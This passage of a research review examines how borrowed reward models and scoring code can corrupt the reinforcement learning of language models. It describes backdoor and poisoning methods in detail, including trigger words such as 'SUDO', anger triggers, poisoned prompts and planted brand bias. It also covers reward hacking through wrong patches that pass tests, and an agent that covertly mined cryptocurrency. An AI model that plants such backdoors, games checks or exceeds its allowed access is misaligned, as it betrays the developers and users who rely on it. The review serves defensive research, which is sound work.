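The first published experiment of this kind appeared in *BadGPT*, a 2023 conference poster. Shi, Liu and colleagues imagined an attacker who offers a reward model and a training algorithm for download to people who want to build their own version of ChatGPT. The policy was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the reward model came from DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers put the meaningless word "cf" into a tenth of the reward model's training data as a trigger, and the backdoor then worked in 97.23% of triggered cases. The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 92.47%, down from 92.72% without the attack. After reinforcement learning, the attack worked on the policy in 98.37% of cases, and the policy's ordinary accuracy was about one percentage point lower than without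 the attack.

The attack was so effective partly because the task made it easy. The answer is one of two words, so the policy will often produce the wrong one by chance, and the reward model can then reinforce it. Shi and colleagues also added "cf" to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which an attacker who had only uploaded a reward model could not do.

Rando and Tramèr tested a harder attack later that year. Their attacker was someone paid to compare answers who added "SUDO" to some prompts and marked the more harmful answer as better. The goal was a universal backdoor that would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request ending in that word. They simulated this with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older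 than GRPO. PPO compares an answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards of a group of answers.

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 73% to 42%. At that accuracy, it usually scored the harmful answer higher. Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data.

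| Share of comparisons poisoned | Reward model's accuracy without the trigger | With the trigger | Does the trigger work on the trained policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with a second pass over the data, or on a single topic |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Larger policies were no more resistant than smaller ones. When asked whether to run over somebody blocking a car, the 13-billion-parameter policy trained without poison replied "Sorry, what?", with or without the trigger. At 5% poisoning, the trigger changed the reply to "Yes! That's the only way to get them out of the way." Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant, but once planted, it also worked on topics that the poisoned comparisons had not covered. It did not spread in this way when the researchers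 trained models on the same data by imitation alone.

Rando and Tramèr describe the method as surprisingly robust, because a single annotator would struggle to corrupt 5% of a large dataset. This is much less reassuring for downloaded reward models. Because the experiment reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning, the poisoning rate affected both the reward model and the policy. At 1% poisoning, the reward model had learned its backdoor from few examples, and the trigger appeared in only one in a hundred of the prompts used to train the policy. Somebody who uploads a finished reward model can make its backdoor as strong as necessary. Getting the trigger into the policy's training is harder, though, because a team with its own prompts may never use it.

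### Who controls the prompts

A team that borrows only a reward model normally takes its prompts from its own users, staff or a public dataset. If none of these prompts contains a trigger such as "cf" or "SUDO", the backdoor has no effect on the policy. The attacker therefore needs a trigger common enough to appear in training, but such a trigger is harder to keep secret because it also sets off the behaviour for ordinary users, who may complain.

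An attacker can get around this by guessing which phrases the team's prompts will contain. For a selective version of their attack, Lai and colleagues searched public training datasets for phrases that are common there but rare in ordinary text. Of the nine they tried, instructions for multiple-choice tests worked best, such as a request to respond with only the letter of the correct answer. On held-out questions with that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from almost never consulting the attacker's server to doing so 73% of the time within 100 training steps. Without the instruction, the rate was about 7%. For Qwen, the rates were 30% with the instruction and zero without it. Medical phrases made poor triggers because the model also began consulting the server on questions that didn't contain them. The attacker didn't need access to the team's data, but had to guess correctly that the team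 would train on public questions of a familiar kind. Somebody designing a poisoned reward model could make the same guess, although nobody has yet tested that combination.

The trigger can also be a type of language instead of a fixed phrase. In *GREAT* (2025), Dutta, Xu and colleagues built a backdoor that responds to anger. GPT-4.1 wrote more than 5,000 angry remarks, and the researchers grouped them by meaning and style and took the most central remark from each group. They added these remarks to violent requests and labelled the harmful answers as better. Most of their experiments used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward model, but they repeated some with PPO and a reward model. With 1% of the data poisoned, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 65.5% of violent requests accompanied by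 angry remarks it had not seen in training, compared with 43.7% for a model poisoned with the fixed word "SUDO". On normal requests the harmful rate was 22% to 24%, so neither model was very safe to begin with.

Angry users are common enough that such a trigger could occur in a team's prompts without the attacker putting it there. Dutta and colleagues did not rely on this, because they put the poisoned prompts into the training data along with the labels. Their results also suggest that the 5% threshold depends on the setting. With 1% poisoning, even the "SUDO" version produced harmful answers to about 62% of triggered violent requests. Dutta and colleagues had limited the attack to one topic, which Rando and Tramèr also found easier, and had tuned the training settings on that same attack.

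An attacker could also put the trigger in the answer, as Shen and colleagues did. The attack then doesn't depend on the prompts, because the policy itself writes the trigger. A chatbot might well open a reply with "That is a good question!" by chance, and the reward model would score that reply highly. The policy would probably then learn to open every reply this way. That would be irritating, but it would give the attacker no secret control. Shen and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

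The simplest solution for an attacker is to supply the prompts as well. The attacker can recommend a matching dataset on the reward model's page, and many users would take both. Anyone who writes an environment for a public registry controls both the trigger and the reward. A team that uses a borrowed reward model with its own prompts is considerably safer than one that borrows the prompts too.

### Bias without a trigger

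An attacker who gives up on secrecy can avoid the trigger problem. The poisoned reward model can add a small bonus to every answer that recommends a certain product, takes one side in a dispute or tolerates insults against a certain group. The bias then applies to every rollout on that subject, so the policy has thousands of chances to learn it.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests a version of this in which the attacker runs the training software. The user wants a chatbot that produces less hate speech. The platform uses a classifier to find the user's comparisons that contain hate speech, swaps the labels on some or all of them, and trains the reward model on the altered data. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons in one set contained hate speech. When the platform swapped 25% of the labels in that quarter, a DistilBERT reward model's accuracy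 on a general test fell from 65.7% to 63.7%. When it swapped all of them, accuracy fell to 59.1%. A user who had never seen the clean model's accuracy would have no reason to find either figure suspicious.

The researchers then trained GPT-2 models of three sizes with these reward models and scored the results with the clean one. Even at the lowest rate, the scores shifted, usually downwards towards what the user was trying to prevent. The effect was irregular, and the largest policy's scores moved closer to zero, which Entezami and Naseh interpret as a sign of lower-quality text. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and no people rated the answers. The study is reasonable evidence that swapped labels on one subject affect a policy, but it is not enough to predict how strongly they would affect a current model.

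Lai and colleagues give a better idea of how strong such a bias can become. During training, the attacker's server attached an instruction to its correct answers, telling the model to copy out a recommendation for Bambu Lab, a maker of 3D printers. The reward component rewarded correct answers, not mentions of the brand, but the update reinforces every word of a successful answer, so it reinforced the recommendation too. On 103 new questions about which printer to buy, answered without contacting the server, Qwen's mentions of Bambu Lab rose from 7% to 68%, while those of Creality, the brand it had previously mentioned most, fell from 64% to 21%. When the researchers replaced the advertisement with insecure program code, the share of insecure answers on new prompts rose from 6% to 72%, compared with 2% for a model trained without the attack. A reward model that rewarded the recommendation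 directly would not depend on a server or on the recommendation happening to appear with correct answers.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement and did not acquire the bias. This fits the requirement that the behaviour must already occur, since the algorithm cannot reinforce a recommendation that the policy never writes. It would be harder for a model to refuse if the reward model favoured one brand in ordinary product advice, because nothing in the prompt would look like manipulation.

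A constant bias has a drawback for the attacker, because anybody who asks the finished model the right question can see it. Recognising it as sabotage is harder, because reward models that nobody has tampered with also have unplanned preferences for certain styles and subjects. Somebody who noticed that a chatbot favoured one make of printer would probably blame the training data.

### Poisoned prompts and an honest checker

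A reward component can also reinforce a backdoor while working as intended. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) attacked training with verifiable rewards, in which scoring code checks a maths answer or runs a program. They poisoned only the prompts and did not change the scoring code, which graded the maths correctly throughout. Each poisoned prompt combined a solvable problem with a harmful request, and included instructions and examples under which a refusal ended the answer before the problem was solved. A rollout that refused earned nothing, while one that complied could go on to solve the problem and earn the reward.

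About 200 such prompts were enough, regardless of the size of the rest of the dataset. When the researchers added them to 8,000 maths problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 75.7% of triggered requests, up from 9.0% before training. Its safety score without the trigger and its maths results both stayed within about half a point of a model trained on clean problems. The trigger is a long block of instructions, which makes it easier to spot in a dataset than a single odd word.

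The attack's success also depended heavily on the policy's existing behaviour. Guo and colleagues first tried their candidate prompts on other models and kept those on which a model sometimes complied and also solved the problem. On one public test of harmful requests, the backdoored model complied 59% of the time with this selection step and 9.3% without it.

Guo and colleagues also compared this method with others. Training by imitation needed only about 50 poisoned examples to produce a similar effect. Poisoning a reward model was the least effective method, because it required control of both the reward model's data and the policy's prompts and still gave too weak a signal to change the policy much. This is the most direct evidence that a reward model is a poor way to deliver a hidden trigger. The comparison is slightly unfair to reward model poisoning, since it used at most 200 poisoned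 examples and the maker of a reward model could use many thousands. Extra examples would strengthen the reward model's backdoor but would not put the trigger into anyone else's prompts.

Reinforcement learning outside language models has similar weak points, because teams there borrow opponents and simulated worlds as well as rewards. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2026), Liu, Cullen and colleagues poisoned a game-playing program through a downloaded opponent that made only legal moves. The opponent occasionally played a trigger sequence, then lost on purpose if the learner responded with the attacker's chosen moves. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the victim's returns by 80%. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), Rathbun, Lin and colleagues used a simulator that could neither read nor change the rewards. If the learner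 ignored the attacker's chosen action when a trigger appeared, the simulator replaced its next few actions with random ones, which lowered its reward. The backdoor carried over to a real wheeled robot, which drove into another robot at a crossing when the trigger appeared. Both attacks changed what happened to the learner but left the team's reward function intact, so a careful check of the reward component would have missed them.

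### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no public report of a production model harmed by a poisoned reward model from a public repository. The published cases are laboratory experiments in which researchers attacked their own models. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites nullifAI as its real-world example of an incident involving weights on a public hub, but the danger in that case was malicious code in pickle files.

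The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because a successful one is unlikely to be discovered. Scanners and antivirus programs find malicious code by recognising what it does on a machine. A backdoored policy passes ordinary tests, and someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by sampling answers at random. A victim who noticed strange behaviour would still have to trace it through the training run to one component, perhaps months after downloading it.

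Two incidents mentioned by Lai and colleagues suggest that developers miss even conspicuous problems during reinforcement learning. An experimental Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which was revealed by firewall alerts rather than the training monitors. OpenAI traced its "goblin" episode, an odd behaviour in a released model, to a reward signal that nobody had noticed until a leaked system prompt drew attention to the problem. Neither incident involved an attacker or a downloaded reward model, but a planted bias could have gone unnoticed in the same way.

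Such attacks may be rare. Unlike a password thief, somebody who poisons a reward model has to wait for a team to download it, train with it and release the result, and then find out which product contains the backdoor. This would suit a patient attacker with a political or commercial aim, such as a company that wants chatbots to recommend its products. The easiest targets would be small teams that train on a public set of prompts with a highly ranked reward model as their only reward, because an attacker could predict nearly everything about such a run.

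## Sound reward models that suit the run badly

Training with an honestly made reward model that ranks near the top of a leaderboard can still make a policy worse. Leaderboards test how a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses, mostly written by other language models. During training, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, which change with every update, and the size of the gaps between scores can matter as much as their order.

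### What a leaderboard measures

Most reward model benchmarks report accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it, for a prompt x, as the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order:

accuracy = P[ sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′)) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, and r_G is the "ground truth" reward, a hypothetical score that perfectly reflects what people want. The sign function shows only which of the two responses scores higher, so a reward model gets the same credit for scoring the better response 0.01 higher as for scoring it 10 higher. Nobody can compute r_G, so benchmarks rely on labels from people, other language models or automatic checks.

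*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the reward model benchmark RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In most of its six areas, the reward model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%, compared with 50% on the original. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The best model in the published ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as to answer without using the letter u. A team whose run depends on such instructions would learn little from the average.

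A more basic problem is that the benchmark may not contain the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues trained several reward models for the same policy, a small open model called Pythia-2.8B. One was trained only on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and another only on responses written by the policy. The UltraFeedback model ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The other model scored 63.0% and 66.0% respectively. A leaderboard made of UltraFeedback pairs would have put the UltraFeedback model 13 points ahead, although it was the worse of the two on the responses it would have to score in training. Reward models with this profile worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

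### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues also studied a property that accuracy ignores, the reward variance:

Var(r) = E[ (r(x, y) − E[r(x, y)])² ]

Each average E is over responses the policy is likely to write. Variance is high if the reward model gives those responses clearly different scores, and low if it gives them nearly the same score.

Suppose two reward models rank a policy's four responses in the same order, but the "wide" model spreads its scores out and the "narrow" one bunches them together.

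| Response | Wide score | Minus the mean | Narrow score | Minus the mean | Either model, after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.5 | 0.53 | +0.03 | +1.34 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.51 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.47 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

Both models have perfect accuracy if A to D is the right order. But an algorithm that only subtracts the mean makes updates fifty times smaller with the narrow model, because it weights each response by how far its score is from the mean.

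Razin and colleagues proved a general form of this for training in very small steps without the division. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. For a simplified policy, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others.

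They tested this with ArmoRM, a public reward model that served as the ground truth. They squeezed its scores together without changing any ranking and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. The true reward rose much more slowly than it did with reward models that misranked over a third of the policy's response pairs. During the first couple of passes over the prompts, one imperfect reward model even did better than ArmoRM's own scores. The researchers had first put all the reward models on the same overall scale, so a model could not look "wide" simply because it used bigger numbers.

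These experiments used the RLOO training algorithm, which compares each response with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which makes the two reward models in the example equivalent, as the last column shows. That does not mean a GRPO user can ignore variance.

Real scores contain noise, and the division magnifies it. Suppose both models add 0.05 to response C for an irrelevant reason, such as an extra heading. With the wide model, C's advantage barely moves, from −0.45 to −0.42. With the narrow model, it jumps to +1.03, the highest of the four, and A's falls to +0.65, so the update favours C over A, the best answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same effect and reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the reward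 came from a Bradley-Terry model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance.

According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), the division also acts as an adaptive step size, so training takes larger steps where the scores differ little. This helps when small differences are reliable, as they are with a strict answer checker, but small differences in a downloaded reward model's scores are often unreliable.

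### Matching the reward model to the policy

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No reward model was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest-ranked, had the highest variance throughout, and training with it raised its scores the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

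Malik and colleagues tested the match more directly by training one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT from the Allen Institute for AI, with PPO and 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained on the same preference data by Direct Preference Optimization averaged 60.3. Well-matched reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about that level, and the best exceeded it. Above a fairly modest threshold, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy's performance.

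Results dropped sharply when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts from those used in the run, and dropped further when it had a different starting model from the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark often failed to improve the policy at all. The gap remained when the researchers repeated these runs with a weaker penalty on drift. The mismatched starting models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. Yet a reward model built on the Instruct version gave poor results when used to train the Tulu policy, so checking that both names contain "Llama" is not enough.

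Their advice is to "take the recipe" of a top reward model, not the checkpoint (its finished weights). The recipe is the preference data and training settings, which a team can apply to its own starting model. This is less convenient than downloading a finished reward model because the team needs the computing power to train one. It still saves the most expensive part, because much of the preference data is public. The evidence comes from one policy, and only from reward models that split text into the same units as that policy. Pairing a Llama policy with a reward model from an unrelated family could be worse, but that was not tested in this experiment.

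Accuracy on the run's own prompts, rather than a leaderboard's, can also be a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 reward models and four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The correlation between accuracy and the policy's true improvement stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. This held even for an improved measure of accuracy that leaves out many harmless errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also notes that reward models of similar accuracy can produce very different policies.

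Shang and colleagues explain this by noting that some scoring mistakes do more damage than others. If a reward model misranks two bad responses and both score below the policy's average, neither becomes more likely, so the mistake hardly matters. A mistake can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response, and training on the true rewards drew it to that response, where it stayed stuck for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, which an accuracy benchmark would count as an error, the policy went straight to the best one.

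Their main language model experiments again used ArmoRM as the ground truth, so "true improvement" there means improvement as measured by another reward model. They found similar trends when a GPT model judged the results, so the finding is less likely to be a quirk of ArmoRM.

A reward model can also suit the policy but not its users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of responses that human raters found accurate and helpful, but only one response in each pair addresses what a particular person cared about. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked that response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Larger models were not reliably better, and InternLM's 7-billion-parameter reward model beat its 20-billion-parameter one in all three subject areas. The new benchmark predicted results after PPO better than two older benchmarks did, with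 a rank correlation of 0.37, but with only six reward models, that correlation could easily be chance.

### When scores rise and quality falls

The clearest example of a good benchmark score followed by a bad run comes from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compared two judge models that write out their reasons before choosing the better response. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and the other was RRM-32B, a larger model trained specifically for judging. The researchers used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with the same settings.

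| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Right choice for a wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Right choice for a wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Neither judge is clearly better in the accuracy columns. The reward climbed steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, but the scores of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

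Lai, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind a judge's choices. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and a judge correctly chooses a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A fixed benchmark would count this as a success, but in training the policy can learn that bullet points earn the reward without the sympathy. Across the judges they tested, plain accuracy correlated with the policy's final performance at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark, while the share of choices that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

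Those last figures probably make the measure look better than it is. They come from a handful of runs, and the researchers had trained several of the judges to give better reasons. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, so some of its advantage may come from the kind of match that Malik and colleagues found important. Whatever explains the advantage, accuracy did not predict it, since the two judges' scores were within a point of each other on all three benchmarks.

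The RRM-32B run is an example of overoptimisation, a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Typically, the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues or the policy moves further from its starting point, while true quality rises at first, then flattens and finally falls. Early in training, the policy can earn higher scores by fixing obvious faults that lower both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Once most of those are fixed, the easiest remaining gains come from exploiting the reward model's errors. For instance, if longer answers usually won in the reward model's training data, the policy adds useful detail first and padding later, and both raise the score.

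A better reward model delays the decline in true reward but does not prevent it. Razin and colleagues found that with more accurate reward models, the policy usually had to drift less to reach a given level of true reward. They also note that practitioners commonly stop training after a few passes over the data, before the decline begins. The reward model's score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it looks the same before and after true reward peaks. Penalizing drift only slows the policy's movement toward that peak and into the decline after it.

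### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model begins as an ordinary language model, and some of what it rewards comes from that model rather than from the people who compared responses. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using ten public reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on RewardBench. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold about 128,000 entries for models based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covers every possible one-token answer, it finds high and low scores that nobody would have thought to look for.

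Two models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one based on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one based on Llama to "freedom". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model's lowest scores went mostly to scraps of computer code, but "homosexuals" got the second-lowest score in its entire vocabulary. Several models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear mostly in the rejected responses of safety training data, so the reward model learns to penalise the word along with the insult. All of these reward models would look like reasonable choices on the leaderboard.

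Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the difference to the language models from which the reward models were built. Using word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question, they found that Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends" and "love". The original Llama and Gemma models already had the same difference in their word probabilities.

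The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings, to rule out differences in the preference data. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. A pair of public Llama and Gemma reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, possibly because their developers used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

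These experiments are good evidence that the base model has a lasting effect on the scores. They are much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers did not train any policies, and a preference among one-word answers may have little effect on a page of advice. The result complicates the recommendation to build the reward model from the policy's own starting model. A reward model built that way probably shares the policy's leanings, and would then be poorly suited to correcting them.

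### Social bias and benchmark rank

A team can't avoid every bias by choosing a reward model from the top of the leaderboard. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, checked this with 24 models that had RewardBench scores, including some chat models that can double as reward models. Higher-ranked models were clearly better at recognising safe and moral responses, with a correlation of 0.80. They also tended to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37, which showed no improvement but was too uncertain to count as a real decline.

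An overall bias score can hide this pattern. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the stereotypical ending of a sentence over its opposite about 51% of the time, which looks almost neutral. But it chose the stereotype in about 64% of pairs on gender and 58% on occupations, but only 43% on race and 40% on religion. The religion figure is based on only 78 pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider study, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

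Different tests of the same bias also gave different results. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about people's jobs, yet it chose the stereotypical ending in about two thirds of the gender pairs on the other test, the highest rate of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. ArmoRM also stood in for human preferences in the experiments by Razin and Shang. This does not undermine their conclusions about learning speed, but their "ground truth" has biases of its own.

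Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a reward model to favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B-Reward was given pairs of endings, one stereotypical but relevant to the context and the other harmless but irrelevant. It chose the irrelevant ending 56% of the time, while the other four models chose the stereotypical one in 87% to 95% of cases. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM's model behaved much like the rest. A team that downloads it could therefore get different biases depending on how the team words its prompts.

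The family of the base model predicted how well a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than benchmark rank did. This fits the evidence on inherited values, although the study is observational and newer families differ in many ways. Nobody planted these biases, but they could reach a policy the same way a planted bias could, and a team that wants to avoid them has to test for each kind separately. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not measure how much of the bias survives training.

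### Where a downloaded reward model works well

Many of these problems disappear if the reward model only chooses among finished responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a question and the user receives the one with the highest score. The spread of the scores doesn't matter because only the top-scoring response is used, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice here. The language model's weights also don't change, so it can't gradually learn to exploit a flaw. A reward model that wrongly favors padding does harm only if one of the N responses already contains padding.

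Leaderboards are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to write 16 responses to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Downloading a highly ranked checkpoint is therefore sensible for a team that can generate 16 responses every time. It is less safe where quality depends on personal taste. On the personalised questions, Ma and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.26 between their benchmark and the results of choosing among 16 responses, again with just six reward models.

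Training with a borrowed scorer can also work, even if the scorer is not specialised. In experiments by Lai, Huang and colleagues, an unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B judged a Qwen3-8B policy, and the policy's average over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 58.1. Nearly all of the gain came from tests of general conversation, while science and coding scores fell slightly. The same policy had collapsed when trained with RRM-32B, a specially trained scorer that was four times as large as Qwen3-8B and scored higher on all three benchmarks.

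## Errors and hidden terms in scoring code

An advantage of scoring code over a reward model is that an engineer can read it, but few people read every line of a borrowed checker. Training reinforces whatever the code rewards, whether a flaw in it is accidental or deliberate. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high scores without doing what the developer wanted.

Many flaws in scoring code never lead to reward hacking. In experiments, the number of errors has mattered less than whether a model can keep earning undeserved reward by repeating a single behavior.

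### How checkers go wrong

A checker can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the type of error depends mainly on what the checker tests and who built it.

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers that are written differently from the reference, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites of an answer. Loose matching causes checkers to accept wrong answers. One of the audited checkers accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, presumably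 because it allows a small relative error.

Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. When researchers gave HumanEval, a well-known set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of some models fell by more than a quarter. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes feeding unusual inputs to a scorer before training, notes that a scorer can also reward code that does not work if it runs only the tests available to the policy or relies on what a program prints about itself.

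Judge models also tend to accept too many answers, and some accept nonsense. Researchers gave judges answers that were only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that often opens a piece of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted these answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. This weakness can ruin a training run. In one run that used such a judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

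### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

Environments for coding agents often give the policy a real bug report from an open-source project and reward it if the project's tests pass after the policy's changes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a wrong fix. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection in which every task comes with a "gold patch", the fix the project's developers made.

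An attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, then tried to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the gold patch on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. One such patch, for a task about encrypted database connections, worked only for the exact file names in the test.

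| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Counting only differences on a case from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a collection that looks fairly safe today may look worse when a stronger policy trains on it. The bottom row is closest to training conditions, where the policy does not see the gold patch. The right-hand column is the stricter measure, because a patch that behaves differently on some other input may be a valid alternative. An earlier version of the audit gave the first figure as 28.6%, and other papers still cite similar numbers. Rajan lowered it after finding that the supposed exploits on three tasks were the correct fix.

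Rajan also checked published training data to see whether tests had rewarded wrong fixes in practice. Developers trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, on 5,016 attempts that they had kept because the tests passed. Rajan ran 873 of these alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model that reviewed the differences judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample from a third, which Nvidia released in October 2026.

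Only some of the wrong fixes look like honest oversights. One patch detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a built-in table. Another removed security checks from a login service. In two of the Nvidia tasks, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the developers had made at the same time, so a patch that did nothing about the reported bug earned the full reward.

The sample of 49 tasks comes from only two of the collection's twelve projects. Language models also made every judgement about the training data, and two of them disagreed on a fifth of the cases in the first set. But even by their lower estimates, a few in every hundred rewarded attempts are wrong fixes. Rajan did not train a policy to test whether rewarding them does any harm.

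### Training with a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran that experiment on a smaller scale. Zhang used GRPO to train a small Qwen coding model on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. Five runs used these original "leaky" tests as the reward, and five used the tests from MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang registered the main questions and the thresholds for answering them before collecting the data.

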